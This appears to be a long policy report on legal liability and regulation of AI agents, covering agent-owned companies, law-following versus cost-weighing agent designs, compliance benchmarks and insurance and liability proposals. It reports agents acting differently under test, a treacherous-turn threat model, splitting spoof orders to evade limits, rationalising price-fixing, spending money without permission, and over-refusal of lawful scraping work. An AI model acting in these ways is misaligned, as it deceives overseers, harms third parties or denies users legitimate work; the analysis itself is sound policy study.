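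The comparison with ships is limited because a ship is valuable and can be in only one place, whereas an agent's software may exist in many copies. Seizing one copy might neither stop the agent nor raise any money, so a court would have to rely on whatever funds it could find.

Pearson therefore asks whether the law should require untethered agents to hold capital. The requirement could influence them only if they had a lasting identity, valued money and kept their assets within a court's reach. Companies that rent out computing power could enforce the rule by refusing to serve unregistered agents, but an agent running on privately owned hardware could avoid this check. An agent might also pay a poor person to open an account for it, leaving victims with nobody worth suing. The rule would also usually force an agent to earn money outside the system before it could afford to register.

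Pearson concludes that capital might make a mostly well-behaved agent more careful but would probably not stop a malicious one, which could edit its own instructions so that it ignored fines. The capital could still be used to compensate victims, and that seems the best reason for requiring it, although no payment could undo some harms, such as the publication of a client's psychiatric records.

In mid-2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and take responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI agent has neither money to lose nor a body to imprison. Milei replied that bankruptcy or confiscation could deter an agent that valued its resources or survival. He is right that an agent that owned a company would have money to lose. But he assumes that the agent would want to preserve the company, when it might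 prefer to move the money and abandon the company.

### Would property make AI agents safer?

Salib and Goldstein made a broader case for letting AI agents own property in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). As Pearson summarises it, an AI agent with its own goals but no rights has no lawful way to pursue those goals, and it can expect people to shut it down if they catch it pursuing them unlawfully. Its best strategy would then be to disempower or destroy humanity. If the agent could own property and make contracts, it could gain from peaceful trade and would have something to lose by attacking.

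Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of winning an agent 1,000 units of what it wants and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Attacking is then worth 300 units on average, which is better than nothing for an agent that can't earn lawfully, but worse than trading for an agent that expects to earn 500 units that way. If the trading agent becomes strong enough that its chance of success exceeds 50%, attacking is the better choice again. Rights would therefore help most while people and AI agents are fairly evenly matched, or while people are stronger.

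Safety researchers worry about this change, which they call a treacherous turn: an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do as it likes. A-corps could speed this up by giving such a system money. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could monitor and confiscate an A-corp's assets, whereas a hidden agent would gather resources unseen. They also expect other A-corps that profit from trade to help defend the legal order. Both replies seem reasonable for an agent of moderate power, but they offer little reassurance if the agent can resist confiscation, or if the other A-corps run on the same model and turn at the same time.

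Even law-abiding A-corps might come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that someone will receive the profits of automation with or without A-corps, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also limit the size of A-corps or keep them out of critical sectors. Since every A-corp has human owners, its wealth would legally belong to people, so the problem at first would be inequality among people. Agents without owners would be more worrying. Pearson fears that the agents that valued money most and had the fewest other goals would end up with the most money.

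Some critics think the approach treats AI systems too much like people, because penalties deter people through fear and pain, which AI agents may not have. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument only assumes that an agent pursuing a goal will tend to change course when an action makes the goal harder to reach. They provide an online simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal penalties. The reply is sound as a general claim, but models in the toner experiment differed greatly in how they responded to fines, so lawmakers cannot assume that every agent would react as the theory predicts.

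### States that have barred AI personhood

At least four American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, the Tennessee law excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines of any type from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

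The sponsors gave varied reasons. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions chatbots standing for election, companies appointing AI chief executives, and suicides among people who had become attached to chatbots. One of the Tennessee sponsors also wanted to distinguish machines from "God-created life". The sponsor of a similar bill in Ohio also cited the belief that humans are made in God's image.

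Other bills were not mainly about AI. A Washington state legislator introduced one after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights. The bill listed AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

Liability was the main concern for some legislators. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The state's House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action after 21 April, so it appears to have failed. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports a September proposal under which AI could not be a person or a shield from criminal liability. The concern about liability is reasonable, but denying personhood to AI does not fully address it, because a company could still put its agents into a subsidiary with little money.

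The laws may not prevent A-corps either. Tennessee's sponsors stressed that corporations could still count as persons, and an A-corp would be a corporation with human owners, but much would depend on the wording. According to BillTrack50, the Oklahoma bill protected only entities that the law already recognised as persons before 1 November 2026, so it might not have covered a new form of company. Pearson considers agents that own property in their own name, which would conflict with these laws much more directly. Registered IDs and a fund that belongs to the principal would not conflict with them, because neither requires the agent to be a person.

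## Should agents obey the law as a constraint or weigh it as a cost?

A company can build an agent that weighs legal penalties against profit, or one that refuses to break the law however profitable that would be. Refusal seems the better design for fraud, price-fixing and other conduct that is hard to detect, while weighing costs suits some breaches of contract. But in tests published in 2026, agents often broke rules because they had not checked them, and neither design would fix that on its own.

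### One contract, two agents

A cost-weighing agent subtracts the expected penalty from the value of each option and picks the one with the highest net value. A constrained agent, which Nerantzi and Sartor call a *machina legalis*, removes every unlawful option and picks the most profitable of the rest.

Suppose a manufacturer has agreed to sell an industrial oven to a bakery. Before delivery, another customer offers $50,000 more for it. The bakery would have to pay an extra $30,000 for a replacement, and a court would award it that sum in damages.

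The cost-weighing agent makes $50,000 − $30,000 = $20,000 more by breaking the contract than by keeping it, so it sells the oven to the new customer and pays the bakery. A constrained agent that counts breach of contract as unlawful delivers the oven to the bakery and gives up the $20,000.

Economists call this an efficient breach, because the manufacturer is better off and the bakery is no worse off. Nerantzi and Sartor say that American law generally accepts the idea, and that an agent with a fixed rule to honour every contract would miss such gains. But an agent bound by that rule could offer the bakery $35,000 to cancel the contract without breaking the law. If the bakery accepted, the manufacturer would gain $15,000 and the bakery $5,000. Strict obedience therefore loses money mainly when the agent has no time to negotiate or the other side demands too much.

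### Holmes's bad man and Hart's internal point of view

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described the cost-weighing outlook in an 1897 essay. He wrote that to know what the law is, one should look at it as a "bad man" does, who "cares only for the material consequences". The bad man asks what the courts will do to him and obeys when disobeying would leave him worse off. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) gives the example of a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws to avoid getting caught with the drugs. It also cites the legal philosopher David Luban, who distinguishes Holmes's bad man from a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and obstructs attempts to collect the money. A cost-weighing agent could easily become a very bad man, because it would pay what it owes only if paying cost less than evading payment.

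The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this picture left out people who accept the rules. They take what he called an internal point of view, using a rule as a standard for judging their own and other people's conduct, not just to predict punishment. They need not think the rule is morally right. A driver with this attitude stops at a red light on an empty road at night and would criticise someone who didn't. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute whether an AI system could truly hold this attitude, but argue that developers can build one that acts as if it did.

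### The case for law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues define a law-following AI agent as one that refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. If a manager told it to raise profits, it would not fix prices. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal's interests.

An AI henchman would have fewer reasons to hold back than a human accomplice. It would not fear prison or testify against its principal for a lighter sentence, and it might hide a crime from the principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to prefer henchmen, because every legal constraint makes an agent a little less useful to its owner. If so, developers will not supply law-following agents to everyone unless the law gives them a reason to.

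Developers could try to give agents good moral values instead. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises why the law may be a better standard. Democratically enacted laws have more legitimacy than principles chosen by a company. They also come from a small set of recognised sources and tend to be more precise than moral rules, and courts can settle disagreements about them.

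O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, without insisting that agents obey every law. They leave the full list open, so a law-following agent might still be free to sell the oven and compensate the bakery. They think the case for legally requiring agents to be law-following is strongest in government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits, and are unsure when such a requirement would be justified elsewhere. Their article therefore gives only limited support for requiring it of an ordinary purchasing agent.

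*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) argues that agents that accept the law as binding would obey it even without the threat of a penalty, and might respect its purpose as well as its wording. Penalties, by contrast, require developers to make agents sensitive to sanctions, which could cost the developers' customers money. It might also become impossible to disable an agent more capable than the people trying to punish it.

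Kolt borrows a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier to show what penalties would miss. An AI system has all the world's financial information and laws, and its goal is "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people might never notice. This is a good objection to relying on penalties, but it applies equally to the *machina legalis*, which also discards the illegal options and then maximises profit. Only an agent that considered a law's purpose would avoid the problem. Kolt concedes that such an agent is much harder to build than one that merely behaves lawfully, and that agents tend to find ways to cheat whatever test a developer uses to tell the two apart.

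### The case for weighing costs

In 2024, Nerantzi and Sartor thought the constrained design feasible but preferred to design penalties for an agent that weighs the law as a cost, partly because such an agent is simpler. It uses one calculation to choose profitable actions and avoid illegal ones, whereas a *machina legalis* also needs a separate module that can overrule that calculation.

This advantage is probably small, because both agents have to recognise an illegal plan, and only the one that weighs the law as a cost must also estimate the chance of detection.

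Their argument from civil law is better. An agent with the rule "never pollute" would shut a useful factory even where the law only requires the owner to pay for the damage. An agent that weighs legal sanctions as costs can handle both compensation rules and criminal penalties by the same method, because it treats the size of the sanction as a measure of how serious the violation is in law.

Nerantzi and Sartor also point out that the law has always had to deal with bad men as well as good ones. Some companies will deploy agents that are indifferent to the law, and legislators need penalties that work on them. This is a convincing reason to keep the penalties, but it doesn't give a company a reason to choose an agent that weighs the law as a cost.

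The proposed hybrid of the two designs, the *machina legalis et economica*, would have absolute limits only for the gravest crimes, such as homicide. For lesser offences, it would obey the law by default and break it only if the advantages of doing so were certain and very large.

The hybrid could be weakest where companies would need it. Business agents rarely have an opportunity to commit homicide, but price-fixing and market manipulation might well count as lesser crimes, and their profits can be large and fairly predictable. It would be safer to divide the rules by what they require. The agent could weigh the cost where the law requires compensation, as when it sells the oven and pays the bakery, but it would have to refuse any conduct the law forbids outright, such as joining a cartel.

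### Unclear and conflicting laws

An agent that weighs the law as a cost can easily handle uncertainty about whether an action is lawful. Suppose a new sales practice would earn $50,000, with a 30% chance that a court would find it unlawful and impose a $100,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $30,000, so the agent goes ahead.

An agent that treats the law as a constraint needs a cut-off for how much legal risk is acceptable, because if it refused every option with any chance of being illegal, it could do almost nothing. Nerantzi and Sartor suggest that a designer could obtain full obedience by giving compliance infinite utility, but this has the same problem, since every option with the slightest legal risk would be infinitely bad and the agent could not rank them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a law-following agent should sometimes take legal risks, but don't say how large those risks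 can be.

They do consider how the agent should estimate the risk. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach radical conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but it would have to ignore any chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. American federal judges already make such predictions when they have to work out how a state's highest court would decide a question, and they could not properly base a prediction on a judge being easy to bribe. The method fails for rules that rarely reach a court, including many that bind governments.

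Holmes defined a legal duty as a prediction of what a court would do, so an agent could combine his view with Hart's. It could find out what the law requires by predicting how a court would rule. When deciding whether to comply, it could then take Hart's attitude and accept the law as a standard for its own conduct.

Agents that work across borders may face several sets of laws at once. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a system that checks texts against thirteen Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal instruments. Such a tool could help an agent discover a conflict, but the agent would still have to decide how to respond. If one country orders a company to hand over customer records by Friday and another forbids it, an agent that treats the law as a constraint has no lawful option. It should then ask a person, although missing the deadline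 while waiting for an answer would also break the law. An agent that weighs the law as a cost would break whichever law carried the smaller expected penalty, which would give each country a reason to raise its fines above the other's.

### Emergencies and unjust laws

Suppose an agent manages a hospital's electricity, and the hospital's permit limits how long it may run a diesel generator. The grid fails while patients are on ventilators. An agent that treats the law as a constraint, and knows only the limit, would switch the generator off when the time ran out.

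Nerantzi and Sartor reply that techniques already exist for reasoning with rules and exceptions and that researchers have tried to let agents set a rule aside when applying it would harm the values the law protects. Necessity is often a legal defence, so keeping the generator on might not be a violation. A cost-weighing agent would keep it on only if the patients' deaths cost the hospital more than the fine, or if someone had given their lives a value in its utility function.

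An agent could also use exceptions to excuse breaking the law. In a simulation, Claude Fable 5 considered calling price-fixing by a more respectable name, and a profit-seeking agent could describe a poor quarter as an emergency. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that somebody must be able to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation. An agent that relies on an exception should at least report it to a person immediately.

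Neither design deals well with an unjust law. A constrained agent obeys it, and a cost-weighing agent breaks it when doing so is profitable, regardless of whether the law is just. Kolt warns that if AI agents enforced every rule perfectly, people could no longer resist oppressive laws through civil disobedience. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly think that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. These concerns are less pressing for a purchasing agent, since its owner can challenge a law in court while the agent obeys it. A developer could also add moral limits so that the agent declines some lawful orders.

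### Violations that nobody detects

The argument for efficient breach assumes the victim gets paid. Suppose the manufacturer's agent could secretly fit cheaper heating elements in the bakery's oven, which would save the manufacturer $20,000 but cost the bakery $30,000 in repairs. If the bakery had a 40% chance of finding out and recovering its loss, and there was no other penalty, the expected damages would be $12,000. The cost-weighing agent would make the switch because it would expect to gain $8,000, even though the two companies would be $10,000 worse off in total.

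The authorities could raise the penalty to make up for poor detection, but only if they knew how many violations they were missing. An agent that treats the law as a constraint would refuse to break it whatever the odds of being caught. This is the best reason to treat laws against fraud and cartels as constraints, since the victims often never learn what happened.

This is also where a developer will find it hardest to check which kind of agent it has built. Kolt expects that highly capable agents will be able to avoid obvious violations while committing hidden ones, and notes that current agents often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. An agent that weighs the law as a cost would pass the same tests as a constrained one if it expected its examiners to catch any violation.

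### Training models to follow the law

Developers already train models to refuse some illegal requests. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), models generally refuse to help people commit crimes because of fine-tuning, and they tend to explain these refusals in moral terms. The law itself plays a smaller part in the training. Kolt points out that Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, a document that guides the model's behaviour, does not list obeying the law among its "hard constraints". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that all such constitutions could in principle be required to begin with a common section that takes precedence over the rest.

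*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests several ways to give the law more weight. Developers could add more statutes and court judgments to the training data, base their written specifications on legal rules, and have legal data labelled so that models learn which actions break the law.

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs no further training. A model answers a request, reads relevant articles of the French penal code, criticises its answer in light of them and revises it. On 1,000 requests designed to provoke harmful answers, this cut the share of harmful answers from three models by 52 to 59 percentage points. That was about ten points more than a similar method using general principles, and it took less than half the computing time. However, the revision instructions also ruled out anything harmful or unethical, so the legal texts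 may not explain the whole reduction. The researchers also chose the articles by hand and tested written answers, not actions.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can durably embed legal compliance in agents, given the findings of alignment research. Okamoto and colleagues' toner experiment gives this doubt some support, since merely mentioning a small penalty could lead some models to calculate whether to comply rather than treat compliance as a duty.

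### Testing whether agents check the law

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested eleven models on choosing images for web pages, merchandise and investor presentations. Half the images were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and a file attached to each image stated which. An agent could always complete the task lawfully. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, the models chose a copyrighted image in about 38% to 50% of trials, so the worst did no better than picking at random. Telling the models to respect copyright reduced this to between 10% and 25%. Without this instruction, people did about as badly as the better models, but when given it they almost always complied.

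Hui and colleagues examined 100 of the violations. In about 45, the agent had never opened the file with the copyright notice. In another 25 or so, it had read the notice but assumed the user already had permission, or lost track of which images it had ruled out. Only about ten involved an agent knowingly putting the user's wishes above the law. Most of these agents were therefore neither weighing the law as a cost nor treating it as a constraint. A rule that made them read the notice before choosing would probably help more than a higher penalty.

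Agents did worse at obeying websites' bans on scraping, the automated copying of their content. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to scrape 1,626 popular websites that prohibited it. Five almost never refused, and the sixth, xAI's Grok, refused 11% of the time. Agents often went ahead even after checking a site's policies. Pasting the policies into the instructions raised compliance above 70% for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Many of these bans are contract terms that website owners seldom enforce against a single visit, so an agent that weighed the law as a cost would probably have ignored them too.

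Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 99.7% of cases when the user told it to ignore a site's policies. It also refused 98.5% of the time when the researchers gave it the same instruction for 269 websites that had no ban, so it was apparently reacting to the user's words and not to the sites' rules. A company that tested only for violations would have given it a nearly perfect score and discovered only later that it also refused lawful work.

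Other researchers want to check agents while they work. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents follow the required rules at every step, even when doing so conflicts with finishing the task. Checking each step matters because a lawful-looking result can hide an unlawful method. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose software outside the agent that would compare each act with the law then in force. This would keep up with new laws better than training can, and the agent could not skip the check. But the laws would be as unclear and conflicting for the software as for the agent, and Blycha and colleagues list testing it in practice as an open question.

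## What could be required before agents are deployed widely?

Investment firms in the EU must already test their trading software, limit its orders and be able to cancel all of them at once. These rules cover language-model agents as well as older programs, but few comparable rules apply to agents that buy or set prices for ordinary companies. Compulsory insurance looks like the most promising proposal for filling this gap where a deployer couldn't pay for the harm its agent does, although insurers don't yet have the data to price it well. In the US Congress, a draft bill from December 2026 would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders.

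### Rules for trading software

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. The definition doesn't depend on how the program works, so it covers a language-model agent that trades shares for an investment firm.

A 2017 regulation requires the firm to test an algorithm away from the live market before using it or substantially updating it, and then to launch it with preset limits, for instance on the size of its positions. While the algorithm trades, other controls must block any order that is too large or priced outside a set range. Staff must monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately, an ability the regulation calls "kill functionality". The firm must also run automated surveillance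 of its own trading for signs of market manipulation.

The limits work well against mistakes but less well against a strategy. Suppose an agent tries to spoof the market with a fake order to sell 50,000 shares, and its firm allows at most 10,000 per order. The limit blocks the order, whatever the agent intended. But the agent could instead place ten orders for 5,000 shares each, and the firm would have to rely on its surveillance software to notice the pattern.

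Testing is also harder with a language model. An agent may respond differently to the same market data each time, and it may change its behaviour if it detects a test. Its developer could also change the underlying model even if the trading firm changes nothing. The firm should probably treat this as a substantial update and test the agent again, but it can do so only if the developer discloses the change.

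The largest gap is cryptocurrency. Most crypto-assets are not financial instruments under MiFID II, so these rules usually don't apply to the cryptocurrency-trading agents that Anthropic found in its records. Those agents came closest to the *machina economica*.

Companies could copy much of this for purchasing. A company could test its agent on simulated suppliers, cap each order and keep a way to stop it. But stopping the agent would not undo an order that a seller had already accepted.

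### Rules for pricing software

American states have begun to regulate pricing software, with very different aims. Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to disclose this next to the price. The law would apply to an agent that charged regular customers more after reading their purchase histories, but not to one that looked only at competitors' prices. It doesn't limit what anyone may charge.

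A second New York law, in force since December 2025, restricts software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. It targets collusion, but only in housing.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. Two retailers whose agents run on the same model and read each other's prices might well be using one. But the law forbids only two things: using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. The GPT-4 agents that Fish and colleagues tested kept prices high without an agreement, so sellers that deployed them would probably be acting lawfully.

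AB 325 does more to address cartels that agents form by email. It lets a claimant proceed with a lawsuit without first ruling out that the sellers acted independently, which helps when the sellers hold the evidence.

To prevent tacit collusion, a state could require sellers to test a pricing agent against copies of itself before using it. Given what Bichler and colleagues found, the test would have to cover the whole set-up and not just the model. It would still miss collusion between agents from different sellers, and a legislature would have to decide what simulated price is too high.

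### General rules and standards

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. If an agent does one of these jobs, its provider must manage risks, make sure the system keeps logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee it. Purchasing, negotiating with suppliers, pricing ordinary goods and trading are not on the high-risk list.

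These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay makes little difference to most agents that buy, sell and set prices, because the duties would not cover them.

Other parts of the Act apply to agents indirectly. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, suggests that these rules will cover agents at least partially, but warns that the law may need updating if agents spread quickly. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A human sales manager should therefore learn that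 the buyer is an agent, though the rule doesn't help if the seller is an agent too.

Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to decide in advance what an agent may access and do, keep people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and give users the information they need to use it responsibly. The advice is sensible, but organisations don't have to follow it.

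American work on standards is voluntary as well. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, started an initiative on standards for agents, including their security and identity.

Voluntary standards can still affect who is liable when an agent causes harm. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without clear industry standards, courts struggle to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. Haykel suggests that legislatures could shift the burden of proof. If a victim showed that the harm resulted from an agent departing from published reliability methods or best practice, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it had followed the standard or, where none existed, had maintained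 reasonable safeguards.

This would reward developers for keeping good records, which seems fair because they hold most of the evidence. It would work badly if the industry wrote undemanding standards for itself. It would also leave another obstacle in place, since Haykel points out that in four states and the District of Columbia, a victim who is even 1% at fault for a harm can recover nothing. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, but he had logged it into his grocery account and so might be found partly at fault.

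### Comparing ways to pay

Haykel sorts policies on harm caused by agents into a "stick" (liability), a "carrot" (immunity in exchange for precautions) and a "net" (compensation without proof of fault). Any of these can be combined with compulsory insurance, larger damages and rules based on the agent's autonomy. These policies differ most when the deployer has no money.

| Instrument | Who pays the victim | If the deployer has no money |
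|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which may then recover the money from whoever was responsible | The victim still gets paid, up to the policy's limit |
| Immunity in exchange for audits | Nobody, for losses the immunity covers, unless another party is liable | The victim may get nothing |
| No-fault fund | A fund that the industry pays into | The victim still gets paid, if the fund covers that type of harm |
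| Punitive damages | The defendant, on top of ordinary damages | The threat has little effect |
| Liability that depends on autonomy | The user of a simple agent, and increasingly the developer of a more autonomous one | The developer may still have to pay |

### Compulsory insurance

Interface bases its approach on British law on self-driving vehicles, under which the insurer compensates the victim promptly and then claims the money back from the party responsible, such as the manufacturer. For an agent, the responsible party might be the company that built the underlying model or the one that connected it to a payment system.

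Insurance can also change what a deployer with few assets does. Suppose a company with €100,000 uses an agent that earns it €10,000 a year and has a 1% annual chance of doing €2 million of damage. The expected damage is €20,000 a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is about €1,000 and it uses the agent. A €5,000-a-year safeguard that cut the risk to 0.2% would save the company only about €800 a year, so it wouldn't buy it.

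Now suppose the company must have full insurance, and the insurer charges exactly the expected damage. The premium is €20,000 without the safeguard and €4,000 with it. The company can no longer afford to run the agent without the safeguard. With it, the company pays €9,000 in total and still makes €1,000.

This result depends on the insurer knowing which agents are safe. If it charged every customer €6,000, the safeguard would no longer reduce the company's premium, so the company would skip it and keep €4,000. Haykel describes the shortage of data on harm caused by agents as a critical bottleneck for no-fault funds, and insurers would have the same problem. A government could help by requiring companies to report incidents, as Haykel proposes.

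Interface admits that there was almost no evidence on how well the British system worked, because self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads when it wrote. A crash is also much easier to notice than an inflated price, and an insurer can pay only people who claim, so insurance would do little for the customers of a secret cartel.

### Immunity in exchange for audits

California's proposed SB 813 would have the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. A developer that passed an audit would gain a defence against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage. In theory, it would then have less reason to hide problems from its auditors.

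Haykel lists several ways this could fail. The certifying organisations would need paying customers and might compete by being lenient. An audit could become obsolete within weeks or months as models improved, and the attorney general might not have the expertise to notice. Developers with something to hide could choose not to apply. They would still face ordinary liability, but agents make that liability hard to enforce.

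The offer might also attract few developers of economic agents, because SB 813's defence covers injury and property damage. The harm a pricing or negotiating agent causes is mostly financial, and developers are seldom liable in negligence for financial losses anyway.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would be narrower. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), it was the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a duty to disclose how they train and specify their models. Haykel explains that the shield would cover only errors made when licensed professionals, such as doctors or financial advisers, use the system, and that developers would lose it if they acted recklessly or fraudulently. The professional would be responsible for the result.

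Holding an adviser responsible for an agent's recommendations is reasonable if she reads each one before acting on it. If the agent makes hundreds of trades for her clients in a day, she would be answering for decisions she had no time to check, and the developer would have less reason to make the agent safe.

Haykel suggests limiting such immunity, either by capping damages or by applying it only to claims from the developer's customers and others who chose to use the agent. The second option is better for economic agents because a company that buys a negotiating agent can bargain over the price and the risk, but the people the agent deceives cannot.

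### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays anyone who can show that they suffered a type of harm on its list. Nobody has to prove that a developer was careless or work out which of several companies caused the harm. Haykel's examples include the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s.

Such a fund suits small, clear losses. Haykel suggests piloting one for financial agents, to cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. If an agent paid a false invoice for €3,000, the fund could check the bank record and reimburse the customer within weeks, at far less cost than a trial.

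The fund is poorly suited to harm from collusion. Suppose pricing agents raised the price of shampoo by 20 cents. Each customer would lose too little to bother claiming, and calculating the loss would require knowing what the price would have been under competition.

Funds can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because a developer whose agents cause harm shares the cost with its competitors. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers might leave to avoid subsidising the others, and the fund would then have to raise contributions or pay victims less. Haykel proposes keeping liability in place behind the fund. The American oil spill fund, for instance, pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. This hybrid also seems better for agents than a pure no-fault fund, although the fund would recover nothing from a bankrupt deployer.

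### Punitive damages for uninsurable risks

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Haykel cites, proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of such disasters in advance, by awarding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was taking that risk.

Suppose a trading agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash that costs €50 billion. The expected harm is €5 million, but the developer would go bankrupt long before paying €50 billion, so it largely ignores the risk. Suppose the same weakness also has a 5% chance of causing a minor incident. Adding €100 million to the damages for that incident would cost the developer €5 million on average (5% × €100 million). The developer would then have a reason to fix the weakness before a crash occurred.

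The idea is a clever way around the limits of liability, but courts would find it hard to apply. They would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would make the award wrong by the same factor. American courts also normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. In the example, the award would be 100 times the ordinary damages if the minor incident did €1 million of harm.

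A small deployer could not pay €100 million either, which is one reason Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. The proposal is unnecessary for most purchasing and pricing agents, because ordinary damages and insurance could easily cover the harm those agents cause.

### Duties that rise with autonomy

Interface proposes five levels of autonomy, based on how general an agent is, who controls it and what it can access. At level 1, an agent performs a narrow task under close supervision. At level 5, it decides for itself when and how to act, with open access to tools and websites. As autonomy rises, liability would move from the user to the developer, because the user has less power to prevent harm. Strict liability might be appropriate at level 5.

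The boundary is not entirely clear. In the paper's summary, responsibility starts to shift at levels 3 and 4, but in a later passage users remain liable up to level 3 and responsibility shifts at level 4. The difference matters a good deal because an agent that negotiates with suppliers but asks a buyer to approve each deal might be at level 3, and many companies would probably set up their agents in roughly this way.

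The scheme would encourage developers to build in approval steps and emergency stops. This is mostly good, but it could also lead them to add an approval button just to keep liability with the user. Many experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent already approve its actions automatically. A court should therefore consider whether the user could realistically have reviewed the decisions, as well as whether the agent asked for approval.

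Interface also recognises the opposite danger, that users will deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expect somebody else to pay. It would therefore keep users responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it as far as they can. This is particularly important for organisations. For example, a retailer, rather than the developer, decides whether to tell a level 5 agent to maximise profit and whether to give it access to competitors' email addresses.

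### Bills before the US Congress

In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the Trump administration wanted to use lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc also reports that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that go rogue. Several members of Congress have tried to settle the question by legislation.

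The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The representatives published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three major bills on advanced AI.

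The lack of human intention is the problem in hard AI crime, but under this liability rule it would be part of the reason the developer has to pay. The rule would also help when the deployer is poor, since the developers of the most advanced models are mostly rich companies. It would help less if the developer were abroad and had published its model for anyone to download.

It is unclear how far the rule would cover economic harm. An agent that hacks a competitor's server has clearly acted against a third party. If a retailer's agent joins a cartel, shoppers lose money, but a court might not find that the agent acted against them. The developer could also argue that the retailer caused the harm by telling the agent to maximise profit. If the developer always had to pay, the retailer would have less reason to write better instructions, so the retailer should bear part of the cost.

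The other two major bills are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to verify models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a change from the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

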